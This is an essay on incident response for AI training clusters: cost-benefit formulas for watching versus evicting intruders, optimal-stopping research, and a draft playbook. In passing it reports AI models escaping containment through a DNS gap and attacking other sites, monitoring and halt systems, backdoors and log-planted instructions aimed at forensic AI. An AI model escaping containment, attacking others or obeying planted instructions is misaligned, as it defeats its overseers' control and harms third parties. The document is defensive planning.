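Monitoring comes first because the other answers depend on it. WithSecure wants responders to be no more than 5 to 15 minutes behind an active attacker. A team that collects evidence from each machine by hand is at least four hours behind, and often eight or more, and in that time the attacker may have moved several times.

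The 72 hours are a target for good teams, not a typical result. In an example from WithSecure's sales brochure, responders contained the attacker on the eighth day, then spent a week fighting the intruder's attempts to stay in. The whole engagement took 20 experts 45 days.

WithSecure is much less worried than Mandiant about alerting the attacker. In under 1% of its engagements, it saw attackers go dormant after defenders acted, and those attackers were all politically motivated. It knows of fewer than a handful of cases, including the Barracuda attack, in which an attacker quickly changed all their methods during a single compromise. But *Clear and Hold*, another vendor's guide, warns that mistimed action can make attackers destructive or drive them deeper into the network.

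The 1% figure is useful, but a laboratory shouldn't rely on it. It comes from one vendor, which also sells the monitoring it recommends. Responders can't count attackers who went quiet without anyone noticing. And most attacks are by criminals in a hurry, whereas Banerjee and Aarne rate governments as the most likely attackers on AI training. If one engagement in twenty involved a government's hackers, 1% of all engagements would equal 20% of the government ones.

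Mandiant also describes an attacker who did react. The intruder at an electronics manufacturer normally replaced their malware every six months. After a second victim kept sending samples of it to its antivirus company, the intruder began changing the malware constantly, including at the manufacturer, which had done nothing to alert the intruder.

WithSecure says that law and regulation now largely prevent companies from delaying a clean-up to gather intelligence. That goes further than the reporting rules, most of which set deadlines for telling an authority, not for removing an intruder. Other practitioners have also come to favour speed. Security Boulevard's *It's Time to Reevaluate Your Enterprise Remediation Strategy* (2023) cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that attackers take an average of 84 minutes to move beyond the first machine. Google Cloud, which bought Mandiant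 in 2022, now calls time "the enemy during a breach". A responder interviewed in TechNadu's *Trial by Fire* compares an active intrusion to a burning building, where containment comes before investigation. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, puts more weight on investigating first and on a pace that staff can sustain for months.

WithSecure had hoped to settle such disagreements with a calculator that would show responders how far into the strike zone they were. It gave up because nobody, including WithSecure, had been recording when teams contained attackers and what happened next.

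### Putting a price on waiting

A calculation can still show which guesses matter. Watching for another *t* hours is worthwhile only if

ΔP × V > k × t + (1 − e^(−λt)) × L

The left side is the expected gain from watching and the right side is the expected cost. All the figures below are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| t | Hours of watching | 72 |
| k | Cost of each hour's delay | $20,000 |
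| ΔP | Added chance of identifying the attacker by watching live | 0.2 |
| V | Value of identifying them | $100 million |
| λ | Chance of serious harm in any one hour | 0.2% or 0.01% |
| L | Loss if that harm occurs | $500 million |

The expression 1 − e^(−λt) is the chance that the harm happens during the watch. At 0.2% an hour, the chance over 72 hours is about 13.4%. Multiplying 0.2% by 72 gives 14.4%, which is close, but over a long enough watch the result would exceed 100%.

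The gain is 0.2 × $100 million, or $20 million. At 0.2% an hour, the expected loss from harm is $67.1 million and the delay costs $1.4 million, for a total of about $69 million. This is more than the gain, so the company should disconnect the cluster. At 0.01% an hour, the total falls to about $5 million, which is less than the gain, so the company should watch.

The two sides are equal when λ is about 0.053% an hour, which amounts to a 3.7% chance of disaster over the three days, or about one in 27. The company should watch only if it believes the risk is lower than that.

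The cost of idle chips affects the break-even less than any other number in the formula, so a team gains little by debating it first. If the chips were free, the break-even would rise only from 0.053% to 0.057%, and if they cost twice as much, it would fall to 0.048%. Halving V would lower it to 0.024%, and doubling L would lower it to 0.026%.

Often k is zero at first, because the engineer's company needs 44 hours to prepare to evict the attacker anyway. The risk of harm during those hours is the same as before.

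ΔP counts only what live watching adds. If the stored logs give the company a 60% chance of identifying the attacker and watching would raise that to 80%, ΔP is 0.2, not 0.8. ΔP is easy to overestimate for the most dangerous attackers. *Modelling the costs and benefits of Honeynets* makes this point about decoy networks, which reveal far less about skilled attackers than about clumsy ones for the same money. Someone with full control of a decoy machine can easily tell what it is. Identifying a foreign intelligence service might be worth a great deal, but a few days of watching probably won't achieve it.

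The formula also leaves out Mandiant's main reason for waiting, which is that a hasty eviction may fail. The company can add this to the left side. Suppose three days of watching would raise the chance of a complete eviction by ten percentage points, and a failed eviction would cost $100 million. The gain would then grow by $10 million, and the break-even would rise to about 0.08% an hour.

WithSecure's four considerations fit the same calculation. Fast monitoring lowers λ, because the team can cut the connection before a theft finishes. Finding more of the compromise makes an immediate eviction more likely to succeed, so the team gains less by waiting. λ is higher when the attacker is close to their goal, and L is the damage they could do by reaching it.

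### Models of when to stop

The formula treats the length of the watch as fixed, but the company can stop watching at any time. Choosing when to stop is an optimal-stopping problem, like that of a house seller who receives offers one at a time and has to decide when to stop waiting for a better one.

*Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2021) applies the idea to a defender who can't see the attacker directly. At each 30-second step, the defender counts security alerts and login attempts, then updates *b*, the probability that an intrusion is under way. The defender earns a point for each step the service stays up, loses up to ten for each step an intruder is inside, and earns a bonus for acting during an intrusion.

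The best policy turns out to be simple:

act if b ≥ α

Here α is a fixed threshold. If the defender has several actions to take in sequence, each has its own threshold, at least as high as the previous one, so later actions require at least as much certainty as earlier ones. In the experiments, the first action cancelled user certificates, the second blocked suspicious addresses and the last cut off all incoming traffic. For several actions, the proof requires that heavier alert traffic is consistently evidence of an intrusion.

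Hammar and Stadler estimated the thresholds by simulation and tested them on an emulated network of 31 components. The resulting policies stopped nearly every intrusion and rarely acted before one began, but they did worse against attackers who set off few alerts.

The first hours in the engineer's case fit this description well. Suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody has broken in, then finds a login pattern 20 times as common during break-ins as at other times. The probability rises to about 69%. That is more than enough to justify quarantining checkpoints, which causes little disruption, but the company might want more evidence before disconnecting 10,000 chips.

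Hammar and Stadler's method is a poor guide to watching a known intruder, because their defender learns nothing useful by waiting except whether an intruder is there. They also acknowledge that their attackers follow a fixed script and that the defender learns when to act but not which action to choose. *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (2023) extends the approach to attackers who adapt. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) extends it to defenders whose model of the attacker is wrong, as a laboratory's almost certainly will be when it faces its first intruder.

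Pawlick, Nguyen and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Timing in Dynamic and Robust Attacker Engagement During Advanced Persistent Threats*, studied a defender who can eject an intruder at any time but may prefer to learn more. The intruder wanders between real machines, where they do damage, and decoys, where the defender learns about them. The defender should eject an intruder from a real machine once the value of what is left to learn falls below a threshold. If decoys cost nothing to run and one visit reveals everything that remains, the threshold is

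ω = T × c / (1 − p)

where T is the time the intruder spends on each machine, c is the hourly damage on real machines and p is the share of machines that are real. The formula gives the damage the defender should expect before the intruder next reaches a decoy. If the intruder spends three hours on each machine and does $100,000 of damage an hour, and half the machines are decoys, the remaining information must be worth at least $600,000. If only one machine in ten is a decoy, it must be worth $3 million.

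When decoys are very rare, the defender should eject the intruder from a real machine immediately. On a cluster with 1,023 real machines and one decoy, an hour of watching the intruder on the decoy would have to be worth more than 1,023 times the damage from an hour on a real machine to justify letting the intruder stay. But Pawlick and colleagues assume that the defender learns only from decoys. A laboratory that sends its logs to a separate server also learns from real machines, so this result is too pessimistic for a well-monitored cluster. It applies much better to a laboratory that can see little outside its sandbox.

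In three of five simulated attacks on a network with 16 real machines and four decoys, the rule ejected the intruder at roughly the best moment. In one of those three, the defender still suffered heavy losses while the intruder spent a long time on real machines.

In *Adaptive Honeypot Engagement through Reinforcement Learning of Semi-Markov Decision Processes*, Huang and Zhu (2019) object that a defender can't know how much there is to learn, and that there may be no limit. They instead reduce the value of information over time, because the defender learns less that is new and old intelligence goes stale. They also account for intruders who recognise a decoy and start trying to mislead the defender. In their example network, the most resource-intensive kind of engagement was worthwhile only on the decoy database, which imitated the attacker's main target.

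Diminishing returns considerably change the earlier example. Suppose watching could add at most 25 percentage points to the chance of identification, and the company gains half of what remains every 31 hours. It still gains about 20 points in 72 hours. With λ at 0.05% an hour, the full watch puts the company only $0.9 million ahead, while stopping after 33 hours puts it about $4.2 million ahead. A short watch can make sense even at risks too high for a 72-hour one, up to about 0.11% an hour. The company should therefore compare several watch lengths, not just three days and none.

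### Three kinds of attack

The following examples use the same $20,000 an hour and $500 million loss as before. The other figures are again invented.

| Situation | Hours | ΔP | V | λ per hour | Gain | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider, unrestricted | 24 | 0.2 | $30 million | 0.2% | $6 million | $23.9 million | Evict now |
| Outsider, restricted | 24 | 0.2 | $30 million | 0.02% | $6 million | $2.9 million | Watch for a day |
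| Insider, weak records | 144 | 0.4 | $150 million | 0.02% | $60 million | $17.1 million | Watch |
| Insider, strong records | 144 | 0.05 | $150 million | 0.02% | $7.5 million | $17.1 million | Act now |
| Poisoned public dataset | 72 | 0 | Any | None from an intruder | $0 | $1.4 million | Act now |

**An outsider with stolen credentials.** The company can lock this person out without knowing their name, so V is the value of finding a foothold that the logs missed. That isn't worth giving the intruder a day of unrestricted access to the weights. If transfer limits and false keys cut the risk to a tenth, watching for a day becomes reasonable. The company should put these restrictions in place before it debates whether to watch, and evict the intruder if the restrictions fail their test.

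Identification is worth much more when the attacker is a **suspected insider**, because an insider who keeps their job also gets new credentials. The 144 hours would allow for the three rounds of planted information described earlier. WithSecure recommends waiting for a complete picture before acting against an insider, unless they are about to do something extremely damaging.

But strong existing records can reverse the answer. Former colleagues say ByteDance's team had a suspect within about a day of finding the altered code. A company with records that good has little to gain from six more days of watching. It could also suspend access for everyone who might have used the account, though that would probably end the chance of catching the insider in the act.

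**A poisoned public dataset.** If the poison arrived in a public download and nobody has broken in, there is no one on the cluster to watch. The company should immediately stop feeding the dataset to the model. If the model has already trained on the poison, the company should halt the run and go back to a clean checkpoint. This is the only one of the three cases in which an immediate halt saves the full $20,000 an hour, because the chips can return to trusted work as soon as the data is clean.

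Investigators may still want to know who poisoned the source, and they can watch the public repository without training on its contents. The company must first confirm that there is no intruder by checking that its copy matches the one the source published. If the copies differ, somebody may have changed the company's copy, and the first two cases apply.

### If nobody knows λ or V

This arithmetic arguably conceals guesswork, because nobody has measured how often intruders on training clusters do serious harm. If a security lead put the hourly chance at 0.01% and a colleague put it at 0.2%, the formula would give them opposite answers. WithSecure couldn't build its calculator even for ordinary intrusions, which are far more common.

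The intruder's behaviour gives some evidence of the hourly risk. The engineer's hunters found two checkpoint downloads in the 16 days between 8 and 24 March, or one every 192 hours, which is about 0.5% an hour. With so few events, a standard 95% range is wide, from about 0.06% to 1.9%. Even the bottom of that range is above the break-even of 0.053%, so the company should not leave this intruder unrestricted for 72 hours. But if the intruder took both checkpoints in one session, they count as only one event. The range then starts at about 0.007%, which is below the break-even, so we can't tell from the downloads whether 72 hours is too long.

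L should include only the additional loss, because an intruder who already has two checkpoints gains less from a third. If that loss is only $50 million, the break-even rises to 0.64% an hour, which is inside the range, so the evidence no longer settles whether to halt or watch. A developer who has lost nothing yet has more reason to act quickly than one whose best model has already been stolen.

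When estimates conflict, the company should average the costs rather than the rates. If it thinks 0.01% and 0.2% are equally likely, the expected cost of the original 72-hour watch is about $37 million, well above the $20 million gain. It would have to be at least 76% sure of the lower rate before watching made sense. Uncertainty on this scale favours eviction because mistaking a dangerous intruder for a harmless one costs far more than the reverse.

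V is easier to abuse, because an executive who wants to see someone arrested can always pick a large enough number. It helps to calculate how large V must be to justify watching. At 0.5% an hour and with a $500 million loss, a 72-hour watch costs about $153 million. With a ΔP of 0.2, identifying the attacker would have to be worth more than $760 million. The executive then has to defend that figure to colleagues, who may ask what the company would do differently if it knew the attacker's name.

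The assumption of a steady hourly risk is harder to fix. An intruder may spend a week reading documentation and then copy the newest checkpoint in half an hour. The company can redo the calculation each time it reviews the incident, counting only the remaining hours and what it could still learn. WithSecure advises teams to reassess a major incident within four hours if they haven't found its full extent. But the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face could take more than 1,200 actions in that time. Against an attacker that fast, the company should disconnect the cluster unless an automatic cut-off has already passed its test.

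## What a laboratory's playbook should prescribe in advance

Before any attack, a laboratory should build and test an automatic cut-off, prepare a clean machine image and replacement keys, and give an executive the authority to stop training. It should also settle in advance how it will choose between halting the run and watching the attacker, because the people making that choice during an incident will be under pressure to get it wrong.

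### Pressures on the people who decide

By 24 March the engineer's company had spent $9.6 million on its training run. Continuing won't recover that money, so the amount should play no part in the decision, but it will be hard to ignore. By carrying on, the team can hope the altered files are harmless and avoid admitting that three weeks' work may be worthless. The same reasoning can prolong a watch on the attacker, because after two fruitless days responders may feel that stopping would waste that time.

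A release deadline is a more legitimate concern, because delay costs money and the company should weigh that cost. But the manager who promised the date may lose a bonus or a job over a delay that costs the company relatively little. Responders are tempted to keep watching the intruder because catching one is more interesting than rebuilding machines.

Holbrook and Reynolds advised managers in 1991 to choose their approach before a problem occurred, so that the response would be prompt. They suggested setting separate actions for each type of violation and each type of offender, such as insiders and outsiders. They didn't discuss sunk costs. Nobody appears to have compared laboratories that decided in advance with those that didn't, so this part of the argument is a judgement about how people behave.

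The company can fix its estimates in advance as well as its actions. Suppose it writes down in January that identifying an outside intruder is worth $30 million. An executive who values it at $760 million in March will have to explain what has changed. In January, nobody knows whether the figure will lead the company to halt a run or watch an attacker, so nobody has much reason to distort it.

### What a fixed rule gives away

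Laboratories have good reason to leave responders some discretion, because incidents differ so much. A rule that always allowed two days of watching would have left Barracuda's uninfected customers exposed, but if eviction always had to be immediate, responders would often go in before they knew what to remove. Playbook writers also can't foresee every kind of incident, and in 2025 few would have written a clause for an attack by another company's AI agents.

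Attackers can also exploit a rule they know. Holbrook and Reynolds gave the example of an intruder who knows that staff check the system at five o'clock every day and waits until afterwards. If the engineer's company always took its cluster offline for three days after a failed hash check, a saboteur could alter one harmless file and cost it $1.44 million, then do it again a month later. If it always watched for 48 hours, a thief would have more than enough time to copy a checkpoint, which takes 33 minutes. A thief who knew that the cut-off tripped at 20 gigabytes would send 19 to avoid triggering it.

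The best compromise is to let responders stop watching the attacker before the playbook's time limit, but never after it. This lets them use their judgment when something unexpected happens, while the limit guards against the temptation to keep watching. To stop early, they have to disconnect the whole cluster rather than block suspicious accounts one at a time.

A laboratory can deal with part of the remaining problem by publishing the principle but not the thresholds. Holbrook and Reynolds wanted users to know which approach a site would take, so that they understood their exposure, and to be able to comment before the policy took effect. A laboratory could tell staff and customers that it quarantines suspect models at once, that people outside the run decide whether to watch, and that every watch has a time limit. It should keep the length of that limit and the cut-off figure secret. It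 could also vary the cut-off between, say, 5 and 20 gigabytes, so that an intruder who learns one figure can't rely on it. An insider on the response team would still know the thresholds, so the laboratory should change them whenever somebody leaves the team.

A company can also weaken a commitment after publishing it. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Anthropic had agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, then softened that language in February 2026. That commitment concerned model capabilities rather than intruders, but a company could rewrite an intrusion playbook just as easily. The playbook should therefore forbid changes during an incident, except those that shorten the time spent watching the attacker.

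### The Coalition for Secure AI's poisoning playbook

The Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the standards body OASIS Open, has published a playbook specifically for poisoned training data. It appears in the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), among several samples written in a format that software can read and partly carry out. It has two working steps:

1. Software scans the training data for shifts in its distribution or for odd labels. It flags any data point that scores above a threshold, which the sample sets at 0.85.
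2. A person reviews the scores, compares them with known signs of poisoning, such as the signatures of backdoors, and confirms how likely poisoning is.

The playbook then ends at the same step whether the responder has confirmed poisoning or ruled it out. It has no instructions for quarantining the data, halting the run, removing the attacker or telling anyone, so it neither permits nor forbids observing the attacker. The omission is understandable because the coalition classed it as a "detection" playbook, but the coalition's sample library has no companion playbook for response.

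The scan would also be of limited use in pretraining. The sample is written for a dataset in a single file, and web text has no labels to check. The few hundred documents that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments would hardly shift any distribution in the data.

The Coalition for Secure AI goes much further in its playbook for memory injection, an attack in which somebody plants malicious instructions in an AI agent's stored memory. It tells responders to quarantine the agent's session, send the response team a snapshot, analyse the planted content, delete it or retrain the agent, and log the incident. A laboratory could start by applying those steps to checkpoints and datasets.

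The coalition's scheme allows for observing an attacker. One of its eight playbook types, "engagement", covers deception intended to disrupt attackers or gather intelligence, such as decoy systems. The sample playbook for poisoning doesn't include engagement, so a laboratory would have to write that part itself.

The coalition's general advice is more useful on evidence and authority. It recommends making forensic copies, including of the model's weights, before containing an attack. In its sample chart of responsibilities, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline and consults the lawyers first. But the chart puts an AI engineer in charge of the technical investigation, and that engineer could be the saboteur. At ByteDance, the alleged saboteur was one of the people debugging the sabotaged code. The coalition tells organisations to adapt the chart, and a laboratory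 should begin by adding a rule about who can't fill these roles.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule, its pause and its halt system

In August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI described its new monitoring in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. If the monitoring finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

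This guards well against sunk-cost reasoning, because the people who want to continue have to prove their case under time pressure. The monitoring requires substantial computing power, which OpenAI estimates at about 20% of that used by the model activity it checks.

In September, a halt took much longer than 30 minutes. On the 20th, an internal research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into addresses, and used it to contact an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and someone acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. In that time, a thief transferring a gigabyte a second could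 copy four two-terabyte checkpoints.

Within a week, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. According to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, the company said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again in future. This left the company to decide when to restart. TechSpot adds that OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a fresh run instead, so at least one laboratory has been willing to abandon its work on a model.

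By November, OpenAI had a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes how the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), the monitoring software sends the system the ID of any job that must stop. When that job next requests output, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses the request. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software temporarily stores earlier permissions. If the control system breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs the system covers, which include all of OpenAI's frontier research.

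OpenAI trains its frontier models without an internet connection and stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

At their fastest daily pace, the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have taken about three actions in 35 seconds. But OpenAI built these measures after models gained access they weren't supposed to have, not after anyone poisoned its data, and the August post contains no rule for poisoned data or a human intruder. Halting a misbehaving model would leave a human intruder's stolen account working.

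The mechanism may not suit the engineer's training run either. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own output, so refusing its requests stops the training. Pretraining on stored text needs no such requests, so a laboratory would need another way to stop it. If the system blocks everything when it fails, a saboteur could also stop every frontier job by breaking one service. Blocking everything is still safer than letting everything run, but the control system needs its own accounts that nobody on the training team can use.

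### A draft playbook

The draft below is for a company like the engineer's. "Evidence" means a documented incident or experiment supports the clause, though seldom one involving a large training run. "Judgement" means the clause seems sensible but nobody has tested it.

| Clause | Rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | Bar every checkpoint, dataset and derived model that the tampering may have reached, before debating anything else | Evidence |
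| Default response | Follow the defaults in the next table | Evidence for theft and rogue models; mostly judgement for insiders |
| Authority | Two approvers from outside the run must agree to a watch, and either can end it | Judgement |
| Duration | Watch an outsider only until the eviction is ready, and for at most 48 hours; watch a suspected insider for at most 144 hours; allow one renewal of 24 hours | Judgement |
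| Stop conditions | Disconnect automatically at the secret transfer limit, and by hand for the other events in the 72-hour plan | Evidence for automation; judgement for the limit |
| Reasons | Write down why the watch is worthwhile before it starts and at each daily review | Judgement |
| Notices | Have a lawyer check every reporting deadline within two hours, and warn other users of a poisoned source once the hashes are confirmed | Law for the deadlines; judgement for the warning |
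| Tools | Keep everything needed for investigation and eviction ready, outside the cluster | Evidence |
| Rehearsals | Stop real jobs without warning and record how long each step takes | Evidence |

The playbook should be a single short document, because a responder at three in the morning shouldn't have to reconcile several policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, overlaps with the company's Preparedness Framework, and the two may define catastrophic risk differently.

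### Quarantine and the default response

The engineer on duty should be able to order a quarantine without executive approval. Experiments have shown that backdoors can pass to other models through harmless-looking data and can survive later training, so a few hours' delay could turn one suspect model into several. A false alarm leaves other teams without a checkpoint for a day or two. To prevent an insider from lifting the quarantine, the playbook should require two people to approve any release, and neither should be someone who could have used the suspect accounts.

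The defaults then depend on what the first few hours reveal:

| What responders find | Default response |
|---|---|
| Someone is copying weights, or attacking other organisations from the cluster | Disconnect the cluster at once |
| The company's own model is the suspect | Halt its jobs at once, then search for anything it left running elsewhere |
| An outsider has altered data or code, and the cut-off has passed its test | Watch under restrictions while preparing the eviction |
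| An outsider has altered data or code, and the cut-off is untested | Disconnect the cluster at once |
| The records already identify an insider | Remove that person's access and start the eviction |
| The records point to an insider but not to one person | Watch under restrictions |
| The poison came from a public source and nobody has broken in | Stop using the data, return to a clean checkpoint and warn others |

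Responders often won't know at first whether they face an outsider or an insider. They should follow the outsider defaults, which have the shorter time limit, and withhold new credentials from everyone who could have used the suspect account. The insider defaults rest on weaker evidence than the others, because the people involved in the most detailed case, ByteDance's, still dispute what happened.

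The two approvers can depart from a default only to respond faster. For example, if an outsider has altered only a few files, the approvers may still decide that the weights are too valuable to risk watching the attacker instead of halting the run.

### Who may approve a watch

No one whose account appears in the suspicious records, or who is responsible for the run's release date, should vote on whether to halt the run or watch the attacker. The approvers still need advice from someone who understands the run, and an engineer cleared by a check of those records can provide it. The security lead hunting the intruder should propose watching but not approve it, because that person is the most likely to want to extend it.

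The company could choose a senior lawyer and an executive from another part of the business as approvers. A small laboratory with nobody senior enough outside the run could ask a board member or pay an outside incident responder to be on call. Each approver needs a deputy, because a plan that depends on one person answering the phone could easily fail on a weekend, when much of the attack on Hugging Face took place.

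If the responders can't reach two approvers within 30 minutes, they should disconnect the cluster. The 30-minute limit comes from OpenAI's rule for its own models and has no special authority here. Having a deadline matters more than its exact length, because without one the responders could keep watching the attacker for as long as the approvers were unreachable.

The same two people should decide what to do if the police ask the company to leave an account open. Holbrook and Reynolds asked in 1991 who should make that decision. A junior administrator under pressure from a detective is a poor choice.

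### Time limits and stop conditions

The 48-hour limit is long enough for the engineer's company to prepare its eviction, which it expects to take 44 hours. The 144-hour limit for an insider allows time for three rounds of planted information. No research supports either figure, and a company with a faster eviction plan should set a shorter limit.

A watch should end automatically when its time runs out. To renew it, the approvers should have to name something it revealed in the previous 24 hours, such as a new foothold or a second account, and say what they expect to learn next. Saying "we may be close" isn't enough. Only one renewal should be possible, because daily extensions would soon make the time limit meaningless.

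Some watches will end too soon under this rule. The intruder at Berkeley left one account unused for six months, so a 48-hour watch would almost certainly have missed it. The company can accept that because it plans to rebuild every machine and replace every credential, including those that look clean. Watching for longer would be a poor substitute for that work.

The playbook can use the stop conditions from the 72-hour plan, with software handling large transfers. For less clear-cut events, such as a sign that the intruder has noticed being watched, any member of the response group should be able to order a disconnection without approval. This will sometimes end a useful watch by mistake, but the company loses far less from that than from a stolen model.

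### Written reasons and notices

Before a watch starts, the approvers should write down what they hope to learn, what the company would do differently if they learned it, and the hourly risk they are accepting. Half a page is enough. If nobody can say what the company would do differently, there is no reason to watch. OpenAI has proposed something similar for its own training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run.

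The record may help the laboratory in court. If it includes the laboratory's estimates and the outcome, the laboratory can also check one against the other later, and would have the kind of data that WithSecure lacked for its calculator. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends reviewing an incident within one or two weeks, without assigning blame. The laboratory should repeat the review after six months, because an eviction that looked complete after two weeks may not have been.

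The playbook should contain a complete list of the laws that require the laboratory to report an incident, with their deadlines, the contacts at each authority, and draft notices with blanks for the facts. It should also name a security contact at every company that shares an important dataset with the laboratory. Responders need these on paper or on a device outside the laboratory's network, since an intruder may be able to read anything on that network.

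### Tools to prepare beforehand

Preparing for an eviction in advance can save more than any improvement in the decision rule. Suppose the engineer's company kept a tested machine image and unused replacement keys, so that it could be ready to evict in 12 hours instead of 44. It would save 32 hours of lost computing, worth $640,000. If an unrestricted intruder has a 0.2% chance each hour of causing a $500 million loss, the faster eviction would also avoid about $31 million in expected harm.

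Being ready sooner also weakens the case for watching the attacker. Much of the argument for observing an outsider is that the company has to wait anyway while it prepares to evict them, so a company that can do so the same day needs a better reason to delay.

The company should also keep an AI model for forensic work on its own machines. After commercial models blocked its work, Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and vet such a model before they need it. Hugging Face ran its model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in its logs within its systems.

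An AI laboratory shouldn't investigate a poisoned run with the poisoned model or any model derived from it. An older model that the company trusts would be better, or an open-weight one from elsewhere, running on machines with no connection to the cluster. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that attackers can target AI forensic tools as well. An intruder might plant an instruction in a log for the model to ignore one account. Investigators should therefore keep the model isolated and check its important conclusions against the original logs.

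### Rehearsals with measured times

The Coalition for Secure AI suggests quarterly discussions of attack scenarios, and practical drills in which teams test containment and measure their response times. The drills matter more for halting a run. In OpenAI's September incident, the alert worked and a person responded within minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed. A discussion might well have missed that flaw, which only a real attempt to stop a job could have revealed in advance.

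Each drill should record separately how long it takes to notice the alert, reach the approvers, stop the job, block outgoing traffic, refuse requests for quarantined checkpoints and cancel an old key, because an overall time can hide a serious weakness. If a team takes 40 minutes to respond, it might have spent 38 of them looking for a phone number or dealing with a cut-off that failed, and the failed cut-off is much harder to fix.

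A few successful drills don't show that a system is reliable. If an automatic cut-off works ten times out of ten, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. About 60 successes in a row would bring that upper limit down to 5%. The laboratory can run most of these tests automatically on small, disposable jobs, and reserve a few for the main run. Stopping 10,000 chips for half an hour costs $10,000, provided the team saves a checkpoint first.

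Regular drills could also help conceal a real response. If the company stops jobs without warning every month, replaces keys on an irregular schedule and sometimes blocks access to a checkpoint without giving a reason, its staff will get used to the interruptions. An intruder who sees the engineer's run stop can't easily tell whether somebody has found the altered files or the company is holding another drill.
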